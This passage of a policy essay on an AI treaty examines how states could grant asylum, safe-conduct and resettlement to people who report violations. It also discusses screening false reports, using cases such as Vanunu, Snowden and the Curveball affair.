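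The AI draft would forbid China from cancelling her passport for reporting a violation. But if China had already barred everyone in secret AI work from travelling, it could argue that the ban on her was not retaliation. A better clause would also limit blanket travel bans, though a government that guards its AI researchers closely would resist it.

Her safest course would be to travel abroad first and report afterwards. A trip to a conference in Singapore, for example, might help her more than any clause in the treaty. Someone who becomes a refugee while already abroad is called a refugee *sur place*, and UNHCR's handbook mentions diplomats, officials and students who have gained refugee status this way. Under the handbook, a person may also become a refugee through their own actions abroad, which could include reporting a violation.

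But her husband and son would probably not be at the conference. A government that worries about defections can let scientists travel but keep their families at home. Even an escape run by an intelligence service may leave relatives behind. In 1985 British intelligence smuggled Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had been spying for Britain, out of the Soviet Union, but his wife and two daughters could not join him until 1991.

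### Refuge in an embassy

People who cannot reach the border might reach a foreign embassy. The local police may not enter it without permission, but it is still on the territory of their own country. According to UNHCR's handbook, people sheltering there are therefore not refugees under the 1951 Convention.

The leading case began in Peru, where Victor Raúl Haya de la Torre led a political party that the government blamed for a military rebellion in October 1948. Three months later he took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia called him a political offender and asked Peru for a safe-conduct so that he could leave. Peru refused, and the two governments took their dispute to the International Court of Justice.

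Colombia lost on both of its main claims, according to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case* (1950). The judges held by fourteen votes to two that Colombia could not make a decision binding on Peru that the offence of the man sheltering in its embassy was political. They held by fifteen to one that Peru did not have to let him leave. They reasoned that a country sheltering someone on its own soil does not infringe the sovereignty of the country that person fled, whereas an embassy sheltering a suspect puts him beyond the reach of the local courts.

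The judges also held, by ten votes to six, that the asylum did not meet the requirements of the regional treaty then in force. That treaty allowed embassy asylum only in urgent cases, and Haya de la Torre faced an ordinary legal proceeding three months after the rebellion. Asylum could protect a suspect from the courts only where arbitrary action had replaced the rule of law. The engineer might therefore have to show that Chinese judges would not give her a fair hearing, and such a finding would insult the government whose permission she needed.

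Peru then demanded that Colombia hand over Haya de la Torre. In a second judgment, the International Court of Justice (1951) found that the asylum had to end but that Colombia did not have to surrender him. The judges declined to choose how to end it, which they considered a practical and political matter. Haya de la Torre spent five years in the embassy before Peru let him go.

Latin American governments changed the rule among themselves at Caracas in 1954. Under the *Convention on Diplomatic Asylum*, the country giving asylum considers information from the local government, but the local government must respect that country's decision to continue the asylum or demand a safe-conduct. The text published by the Organization of American States (OAS) also lets the country giving asylum judge how urgent the case is. WordDisk's *Convention on Diplomatic Asylum* lists fourteen states that ratified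 it, none of them nuclear-armed.

A recent case shows what the improved rule can achieve. In November 2025 Mexico's embassy in Lima granted asylum to Betssy Chávez, a former prime minister of Peru accused of conspiring in an attempt to dissolve Congress. Peru called this an unfriendly act and broke off relations, according to Xinhua's *Peru announces resumption of diplomatic relations with Mexico* (2026). In August 2026 it restored relations and let her leave, while reserving the right to seek her extradition. Cadenas (2026), in *Betssy Chávez en México*, reports that Peru's foreign ministry said it granted the safe-conduct because of its obligations under the Caracas convention. Although both countries had ratified the convention, Chávez waited about nine months, which was still much better than five years.

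China has made no such commitment, but it did let the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife leave the American embassy in Beijing and fly out of the country. They had entered the embassy after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. They left a little over a year later because of long negotiations, not because of any right to go. Fang was also famous, and an unknown engineer with a child might not get past the guards at the gate.

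A treaty on weapons or AI could copy the Caracas rule and extend it to the inspectorate's own offices, which would make something like Szilard's walk-in offices workable. Anyone who took refuge there would still need the accused state to let them leave the country.

### Crossing other countries

Someone who has left home may still be unable to reach a country that will take them. Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave journalists secret documents about American surveillance, flew from Hong Kong to Moscow in June 2013. The United States had revoked his passport, and he spent more than a month in the airport's transit area. When the president of Bolivia flew home from Moscow in early July, several European countries closed their airspace to his plane because of a rumour that Snowden was aboard. Bolivia, Venezuela and Nicaragua then offered Snowden asylum, but he could not safely reach any of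 them.

On 1 August 2013 Russia granted Edward Snowden asylum for a year, and he has remained there. This was bad for his freedom and also for his reputation, because American officials could more easily portray him as a tool of a rival. An engineer who has few countries to flee to may likewise end up in the one that gains most from her secrets.

Safe-conduct documents would solve part of this problem. If every member state had agreed in advance to accept them, the engineer could cross those countries without a passport from her own government. The AI draft requires member states to provide the documents but does not specify which one would issue hers. The inspectorate might be a better issuer, because it already knows that she made a report. Under the 1951 Convention, countries are only required to issue travel documents to refugees who are lawfully staying there, so these documents come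 too late for the first journey.

### Whether any country must admit her

International law does not give people a general right to receive asylum. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 recognises a right to seek and enjoy asylum from persecution, but governments avoided promising to grant it. A UN conference in 1977 tried to write a binding convention on asylum and failed. The OAS's *Convention on Territorial Asylum* (1954) expresses the traditional view that each state may admit whomever it chooses and that other states have no grounds for complaint. This rule protects a state that grants asylum from objections by the accused government, but it does not help a family that no state will admit.

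Non-refoulement is narrower than asylum. It stops a country from returning someone to danger, but the country may still be able to send that person to a safe third country. European Union law goes further and requires member states to grant refugee status to people who qualify.

The nuclear model's right of asylum would replace this discretion with a duty. The right applies while a reporter is still in danger at home, so a member state could not reject an application merely because it came from abroad. The applicant would still have to get out of their home country.

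### When punishment counts as persecution

Under existing law, the engineer would have to prove that she feared persecution and not just prosecution. UNHCR's handbook describes a refugee as a victim of injustice, "not a fugitive from justice". Someone who breaks an ordinary law for political reasons is not a refugee just because they fear the usual punishment, and most secrecy laws look like ordinary laws.

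There are exceptions when a prosecution is a pretext for punishing someone's opinions, or when the likely punishment is excessive or arbitrary. Under the handbook, officials should consider the applicant's opinions, motives and actions, and the nature of the law and the prosecution. A closed trial and a very long sentence would therefore strengthen the engineer's claim considerably.

Lawyers disagreed about how this test applied to Snowden. Alicia Triche, an immigration lawyer writing in *The Federal Lawyer* (2013), had little doubt that he had expressed a political opinion. It was harder to show that the United States was prosecuting him for it, or that his punishment would be disproportionate. Geoff Gilbert, who edited the *International Journal of Refugee Law*, firmly believed that Snowden faced prosecution, not persecution.

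People who expose corruption have done somewhat better. The National Whistleblower Center quotes an American appeals court ruling, *Grava*, which held that official retaliation for exposing government corruption can amount to persecution for political opinion. The person need not hold a wider political theory if the corruption is "inextricably intertwined with governmental operation". By analogy, exposing a government's secret breach of a treaty could express a political opinion. But the analogy is imperfect because corrupt officials usually enrich themselves, whereas a secret weapons laboratory may be carrying out national policy.

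An immunity clause would strengthen an asylum claim even if the accused state ignored it. Asylum officials may judge a foreign prosecution against their own country's law and international human-rights agreements. If China had promised not to punish people for reporting violations, it could hardly describe the engineer's prosecution as routine law enforcement. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Refugee Convention may need an amendment or supplementary agreement to ensure that people who report AI violations qualify as refugees. Writing a separate right of asylum into the new treaty would be easier than reopening a convention with nearly 150 members.

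The engineer's own work could also count against her. The Refugee Convention excludes anyone when there are serious reasons to think they have committed a crime against humanity or a serious non-political crime. The drafters suggest that a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence might become a crime against humanity. If governments adopted that suggestion, the researchers who know most about a secret project might lose their claim to refugee status because they had worked on it.

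She would also need to prove that she made the report, which the inspectorate is supposed to keep secret. The inspectorate could give the receiving country a confidential certificate confirming that she made a protected report, without disclosing its contents, but neither draft provides for one.

### Extradition and kidnapping

Once she is abroad, her government may request her extradition. Countries generally have no duty to extradite without a treaty, and the United States and China do not have one with each other. Many extradition treaties also exclude political offences, and espionage is a classic example. A government can try to avoid that exclusion by adding a charge for an ordinary crime. The American charges against Snowden included theft of government property.

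The nuclear model also creates a risk that people who report violations will be extradited. A member state that finds a person accused of a crime under the convention must try them, extradite them or, in some circumstances, surrender them to the International Criminal Court. If a weapons engineer reported a bomb she had helped to build, the government she accused could therefore request her return to face charges for that work. The host could refuse by trying her itself, but she would then be prosecuted in the country where she had sought protection. The treaty should forbid sending a reporter back to the state she has accused, whatever the charge.

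Refugee status does not rule out return in every case. The Refugee Convention lets a country send back a refugee whom it has reasonable grounds to consider a danger to its own security. The engineer's disclosures might endanger China, but that would not make her a danger to Norway. The UN Convention against Torture gives stronger protection, because it forbids returning anyone, even for security reasons, to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing they would face torture.

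Israel abducted Mordechai Vanunu instead of seeking his extradition. In September 1986 he was in London, telling the *Sunday Times* about the Israeli nuclear reactor where he had worked. An Israeli agent befriended him and persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. He was already a prisoner when the newspaper published his story a few days later. Refugee status in Britain would not have stopped this, because he needed bodyguards, or at least someone to warn him against the trip.

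His case also shows that an offer of asylum can do little for someone who cannot leave. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban. Norway rejected his asylum request that year because he had made it from outside Norway. If Norway had been bound by the nuclear model and he had originally reported to the model's Agency, Norway could not have rejected him for that reason, but he would still have needed Israel's permission to leave.

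### Making a new life abroad

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, got further than Vanunu. In August 1995 he drove to Jordan with his brother, their wives, both Saddam's daughters, and their children. King Hussein gave them refuge, and UN inspectors interviewed Kamel in Amman. Iraqi officials feared what he would reveal, so they handed over a huge collection of documents and admitted that Iraq had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads.

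Iraqi opposition groups wanted little to do with him because he had served Saddam so closely, and he became isolated in Jordan. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and went home with his family. Within days, members of his own clan killed him and his brother.

Kamel was not a typical reporter, and no treaty can stop a homesick person from returning. But even after he had escaped with his wife and children and been admitted to another country, he lacked a secure future outside Iraq. For the engineer, a secure future would mean permanent residence, work that used her training, schooling for her son and perhaps a new name. The Refugee Convention covers some of this, including rights to work and to use the courts, but it does not guarantee a job or police protection.

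The International Criminal Court is the international body with the most relevant experience of resettling people. Its witness unit can move people whose testimony puts them in serious danger, but the court has no territory to house them, so it negotiates relocation agreements with individual countries. Only about two dozen of its roughly 125 members have signed one. A special fund helps willing countries that cannot afford the costs. An inspectorate with similar powers would also have to negotiate places with each government separately.

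Even the court's host country can be reluctant to grant asylum. In 2011 three Congolese prisoners came to The Hague to testify and implicated their own president in an attack on a village. They then asked the Netherlands for asylum, saying they would be in danger at home. The court kept them in detention for about three years while Dutch judges considered their claims. The Netherlands refused because it suspected the men of serious crimes, and they returned to Congo in 2014. These witnesses are much like the people an inspectorate most wants to hear from, who know about a violation because they took part in it.

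National governments have sometimes moved faster on their own. A 1949 American law lets the CIA and immigration authorities admit up to 100 people a year for permanent residence if this serves national security or intelligence. The limit includes immediate family, so it would cover about 25 families of four. Officials can waive the usual grounds for refusing entry, which would help an engineer with a compromising past. In 1992, Congress offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced fields.

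Both laws show that a rich country can resettle weapons specialists without waiting for a treaty. But they served American interests and gave nobody a right to resettlement. Such a law might well admit an engineer who exposed a Chinese laboratory, but one who exposed an American laboratory would have to seek protection from another country.

### Taking witnesses and their families out together

In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the UN Security Council tried to address both the difficulty of leaving the country and the risk to family members left behind. The resolution required Iraq to give inspectors private access to anyone they wanted to interview, inside or outside the country, and allowed the inspectors to help interviewees and their families travel abroad. Unlike either model treaty, it applied to a particular government, which it warned of "serious consequences" if violations continued.

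The UN inspectors never conducted an interview abroad. By 7 March 2003 they had asked 38 people for private interviews inside Iraq, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that day that he intended to request interviews abroad soon. The inspectors left Iraq less than two weeks later, just before the American-led invasion.

Lack of time was only part of the reason. The resolution required Iraq to allow the interviews, but the scientists could refuse, and many presumably feared what would happen to them or their relatives if they accepted. Blix had said early on that his team would not abduct people or serve as a defection agency. It was also unclear how many relatives a scientist could bring. A spouse and two children might fit on one flight, but parents, siblings, nieces and nephews could easily number twenty or more, and the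 government could punish anyone who stayed.

Two facts weaken this episode as evidence against such powers. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, so many scientists had none to reveal. The inspectors also had less than four months, while a permanent inspectorate could build trust and a routine. Still, if a Security Council resolution backed by an army on the border could not get one family out for an interview, an ordinary treaty is unlikely to do so if the government is determined to prevent it.

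Both drafts are weakest in protecting relatives. The AI draft forbids China from harming the engineer's parents, but the police could question them every week or stop their pension on a pretext. Once she was abroad, threats to them might also persuade her to stop cooperating or come home. Receiving countries usually admit a refugee's spouse and young children but often leave out parents. If the parents could leave China, admitting them would cost little and remove one means of pressure.

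### What member states could promise without the accused state

A group of willing countries could guarantee everything the engineer needs after she arrives. They could accept the inspectorate's certificate as sufficient for admission, grant permanent residence to her and a defined list of relatives, refuse extradition to the accused state, and pay for housing and security. They could also pledge places in advance, so that no family had to wait while governments decided which of them would take it. Ten countries that each offered places for five families a year could take fifty families annually, probably far more than an inspectorate would need. None of this requires China's consent, and the countries could start before China joined any treaty.

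People who flee after reporting violations need help from the countries along their route, which could also commit in advance to providing it. Whether they can leave home, and whether their relatives there are protected, depends on the accused state. Portnoy doubted in 1971 that anyone could protect their right to travel against a hostile government, and little since then suggests he was wrong. A treaty can prohibit obstruction and set penalties for it, but a person's family may already be in prison by the time anyone applies them.

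If the inspectorate requests a safe-conduct for one named engineer, it reveals to her government who made the report. She would be safer leaving on a trip that looked routine. A treaty could require states to let all their specialists attend regular technical meetings abroad, with their families, so that one engineer's departure did not stand out. Governments with secret projects would strongly dislike this, and might leave their most important people off their list of specialists.

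For now, asylum would mainly help people who can already travel, such as scientists who attend conferences, diplomats, employees of foreign suppliers and engineers posted abroad. It would do much less for a technician in a closed military town. That is a serious limit, but people who can travel can still expose major violations, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he defected during a trip to France and revealed the Soviet germ weapons programme.

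## Would rewards and asylum bring false reports?

Asylum is easiest to give to people who are already abroad, and some of them will have no real violation to report. Anyone who wants money or a visa has a reason to invent one, and if the treaty's terms are public, they can learn from them what kind of story to tell.

Other false reports come from honest mistakes and hoaxes. Rotblat compared hoaxes to false calls about bombs on aircraft, a nuisance that communities learn to handle. He also warned that a government planning to break the treaty might send a flood of false reports to discredit the system. This would take little effort. Two people sent nearly half of the tips that the SEC, the US financial regulator, received in 2025, and a government could assign hundreds of people to the task.

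### The engineer called Curveball

The best-known false report about forbidden weapons came from an asylum seeker. In November 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, flew to Munich on a tourist visa and applied for asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* (2005), he first told officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. After they sent him to a refugee centre near Nuremberg, he changed his story and told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had led a team equipping trucks to brew germ weapons.

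The BND questioned him until September 2001 and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed almost 100 reports under the code name Curveball. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the official inquiry into the failure, found that this change was based largely on Curveball's reports. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the invasion of Iraq began about six weeks later.

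The laboratories did not exist. Al-Janabi's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the project began. According to the American reports, he witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was out of Iraq at the time. German officials told the Los Angeles Times that he had only passed on rumours of an accident. His words were translated from Arabic or English into German and then into English, which may have introduced some of the errors. The CIA first interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew the reports two months later.

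### What part asylum played

The CIA's explanation, which the WMD Commission reports as a hypothesis, was that he wanted permanent asylum. The timing of his cooperation is consistent with this. In December 2002 a CIA officer wrote that he had been "more forthcoming and cooperative when he needed resettlement assistance", and officials told the Los Angeles Times that he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, after Germany had granted him asylum.

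Al-Janabi explained it differently when he admitted the lie in 2011. In Fox News' *Iraqi defector admits lying about WMD to topple Saddam Hussein*, he says he had the chance "to fabricate something to topple the regime". According to DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report*, he also denied that the story had anything to do with his asylum claim, which he said Germany had approved on 13 March 2000. If that date is right, he kept talking to the BND for about 18 months after the approval. This weakens the visa explanation but doesn't rule it out, because he had started the story earlier and may have feared the consequences of retracting it. He also had an obvious reason to claim a patriotic motive.

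The BND gave him a furnished flat and enough money to live on without working. He and his family became German citizens in 2008, according to The Week's *Exposed*. I think he probably first lied in the hope of getting asylum, and the support that followed gave him good reason to keep lying.

He was not the only émigré with a doubtful story. A former DIA official who helped question about 50 Iraqis in Germany told the Los Angeles Times that most of what they said was "garbage". Intelligence officers expected exaggeration, so the more important question is why they did not screen out his story.

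### Where the checking failed

The DIA's human intelligence branch did not try to verify Curveball's claims. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a conduit and that analysts were responsible for judging the source. The CIA's analysts could test whether his account was consistent and technically possible, and they found that it was. It also matched what they already believed. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly used, analysts suggested that Iraq might have built a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

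The supporting evidence was much weaker than it looked. Three other people had each supplied one report of mobile facilities. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, which reappeared in the October assessment. Another, also an asylum seeker, took back his account a year after that assessment. Photographs confirmed that certain buildings stood where Curveball said they did, but this showed only that he knew the buildings. One analyst argued that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and a colleague replied that Curveball had got them there too.

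Better checks on Curveball's story were possible. The Guardian reports that German officers had travelled to Dubai by the end of 2000 to interview his former boss, who called him a liar. On 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors spent three and a half hours at the warehouse where Curveball claimed to have assembled a truck. They found the wall but no garage doors where he had described entrances, and their samples contained no trace of germ agents. The Los Angeles Times reports that American officials ignored the result.

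His case is good evidence that asylum can attract a convincing liar. But one short visit exposed him, and a government that wanted to know whether he was telling the truth could have waited for the visit.

### What happens to a thousand reports

Suppose an inspectorate receives 1,000 reports, of which five are true. Its first screening passes 90 per cent of the true reports and 5 per cent of the false ones, so four or five true reports get through along with about 50 false ones. Only about 8 per cent of the reports that pass are true, even though the screening is fairly accurate, because so many of the original reports were false.

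A second check with the same error rates changes this a great deal, provided that it is independent of the first.

| Stage | True reports left | False reports left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| After one check | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| After two checks | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |
| After three checks | 3.6 | 0.1 | 97% |

The fractions are averages over many such batches. Each check also rejects a tenth of the true reports that reach it, so an honest reporter who goes through three checks has a 27 per cent chance of being wrongly dismissed.

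Independence matters because a second check that relies on the same information as the first tends to make the same mistakes. Curveball passed several checks of this kind. If half of the false reports that fool the first check also fool the second, only 14 per cent of the reports that pass both are true, instead of 62 per cent.

If a violator adds 9,000 false reports, about 504 reports survive the first check, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are true. A second independent check raises that share to 14 per cent, and a third to about 74 per cent. The inspectorate can still find the true reports, but it has to carry out more than nine times as many second checks. That might be manageable if a second check means looking at a satellite picture, but it would be unworkable if it means visiting a site.

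The same arithmetic applies to a promise of asylum and money. Suppose the promise doubles the true reports to ten and quadruples the false ones to 3,980. After two checks, about eight true reports and ten false ones remain. The share that are true has fallen from 62 to 45 per cent, but the inspectorate now hears of twice as many violations. Whether the promise is worth making depends on what the reports lead to. Ten false reports would do little harm if they led to quiet requests for information, but might wreck the treaty if they led to demands to inspect missile bases.

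### Rules against lying, and what they cost honest people

Designers have proposed several rules to discourage false reports, and each makes reporting harder or riskier for someone who is telling the truth.

| Proposal | Rule | Cost to an honest reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | Ignore anonymous reports, investigate the reporter before acting, and perhaps punish deliberate lies | She must give her name, and inquiries about her may alert her employer |
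| Szilard | The reward goes back to the accused government if the information proves invalid | She may have to repay it if the government moved the evidence in time |
| Baker and colleagues | Pay only when someone can independently confirm the allegation | She has no money while she is fleeing, and none at all if inspectors cannot get in |
| Scher and colleagues | Allow anonymity, but protect only credible information given in good faith | She cannot know beforehand whether officials will believe her |

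Ignoring anonymous reports seems like a mistake. If a letter gives the address of a hidden data centre, inspectors can check the building without knowing who wrote it. A name mainly helps them judge motive and access, and Curveball misled the BND even though it knew his name from the start. Investigating the reporter first is also dangerous while she is still in her home country. German officers could safely question Curveball's former boss because Curveball had already left Iraq, but a call to an engineer's current boss could put her in prison. It would be better to check the claim first and ask for a name only when someone wants asylum or a reward.

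Penalties for lying might deter hoaxers, but an honest mistake can look like a lie, so an engineer who is only fairly sure of what she saw may stay silent for fear of being punished. Penalties are also hard to apply to a liar who already has refuge, since the host country may not be allowed to send him back into danger.

Paying only for confirmed reports is the most sensible of these rules, because it removes most of the profit from making up reports. An inspectorate could ease the burden on reporters by covering their immediate expenses.

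Asylum cannot wait for confirmation in the same way, because the danger starts when she reports. The length of her stay should not depend on the value of her information either, since that would give her a reason to embellish it for her hosts, as Curveball apparently did. A fairer rule would offer temporary protection once the inspectorate had verified her job and the dates she held it, and make it permanent if she would be in danger at home. An honest person with one modest fact would then get the same protection as someone with a sensational story. Some people would still invent a modest fact, but that is a smaller problem than a detailed account of a nonexistent weapons programme.

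The AI draft would also be safer if "credible" meant that inspectors could check the information, whatever impression the person made. CIA analysts believed Curveball partly because he supplied so much technical detail. A BND analyst found it harder to assume Curveball was lying because he had not claimed expertise in biological weapons or access to other secret programmes. An honest electrician who has seen one odd room may well sound less convincing than he did.

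### Portnoy's three steps

Portnoy thought a good screening procedure would solve most of the problem of false reports. His model was the European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered complaints for the European Court. By 1970 it had received more than 4,600 applications. It rejected about 4,400 without asking the accused government to comment, and about 150 more after hearing from the government. Of the 53 that remained, 39 raised the same issue, so the Commission combined them. It sent on about 18 cases, or roughly one application in 250.

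These figures show that a small international body can handle many complaints. They are less useful as a guide to false reports, because the Commission could reject an application on legal grounds, such as the applicant's failure to go to the national courts first, and many of the people it rejected were presumably telling the truth. It also rarely had to uncover something that a government was hiding.

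For arms control, Portnoy proposed the following steps:

1. The authority sends each report to the accused state's rival, which compares it with its own intelligence and decides whether to pursue it.
2. If the rival is seriously concerned, the accused state has to explain. It can submit documents and, where necessary, allow an inspection.
3. If the accused state cannot or will not show that it has kept the treaty, and does not correct the violation, the other parties apply sanctions.

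The Curveball affair is a fair test of the first step, because the United States was using its own intelligence to judge a report about an adversary, Iraq. It judged the report badly. A rival may be too ready to believe the worst, or may want the accusation to be true, so its opinion should not count as an independent check.

The third step has a related problem because an innocent government may be unable to prove that something does not exist. A former CIA official told the Los Angeles Times that after Powell's speech the Iraqis searched their own country for the trailers, terrified that the story was real. The WMD Commission found that American analysts had in effect required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Under Portnoy's rule, Iraq could have faced sanctions over laboratories that Curveball made up.

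### Whether the first step would expose the reporter

Portnoy did not discuss what sending reports to a rival might reveal about the people who wrote them. The rival would usually have good reason to protect a useful source, but the accused state tries hardest to penetrate the rival's intelligence service. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling the identities of the agency's Soviet sources to Moscow, which executed several of them.

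The rival may also decide that using the information is worth the risk of exposing the source. In January 2003 CIA officers warned colleagues to conceal the source of the Curveball material, because his family in Iraq would be killed if anyone exposed him. Powell then told the Security Council about an eyewitness who had been at the site when 12 technicians died. Powell did not name him, but if the story had been true, Iraqi security officers could have begun their search with the survivors.

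The danger in step one is real, but an inspectorate could reduce it. Its own staff could discard the obviously worthless reports before any government saw them, as the human rights commission did. For the rest, it could ask several governments for pictures of twenty sites without revealing which one interested it or why. The AI draft by Scher and colleagues would make this difficult because it requires that the United States and China see every report, so an accused government could read a report before anyone had checked it.

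Secrecy can also make false reports harder to detect. The BND kept the Americans away from Curveball to protect him, which also shielded his lie for four years. An inspectorate should let at least two people, preferably from different countries, question a reporter separately, without telling the second what the first concluded.

### How the International Atomic Energy Agency uses outside information

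The IAEA has long had to judge accusations from governments. Scher and colleagues note that its staff must keep such material confidential and face criminal penalties for leaks.

In 1992 the IAEA's own samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The United States then supplied satellite pictures of two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The pictures independently strengthened the case against North Korea, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. Despite the stronger evidence, North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

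The agency has also caught a forgery. In early 2003 the United States gave it letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. IAEA staff compared their format and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and consulted outside experts. On 7 March the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. American intelligence agencies had relied on the story without authenticating the documents, and the WMD Commission later criticised this failure.

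For its November 2011 report on Iran, the agency used information from more than ten countries and its own findings. It looked for agreement on technical details, dates, and the people and organisations involved. This is a reasonable method, but ten governments can agree because they all heard the same story from one defector, so the agency also needs to ask where each government got its information.

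Iran called some of the documents forgeries and complained that it could not examine them properly. The IAEA could not share copies of everything because the governments that supplied the material had restricted its use. An inspectorate protecting an engineer would have the same difficulty, which is another reason to base its case on what inspectors find rather than on her report.
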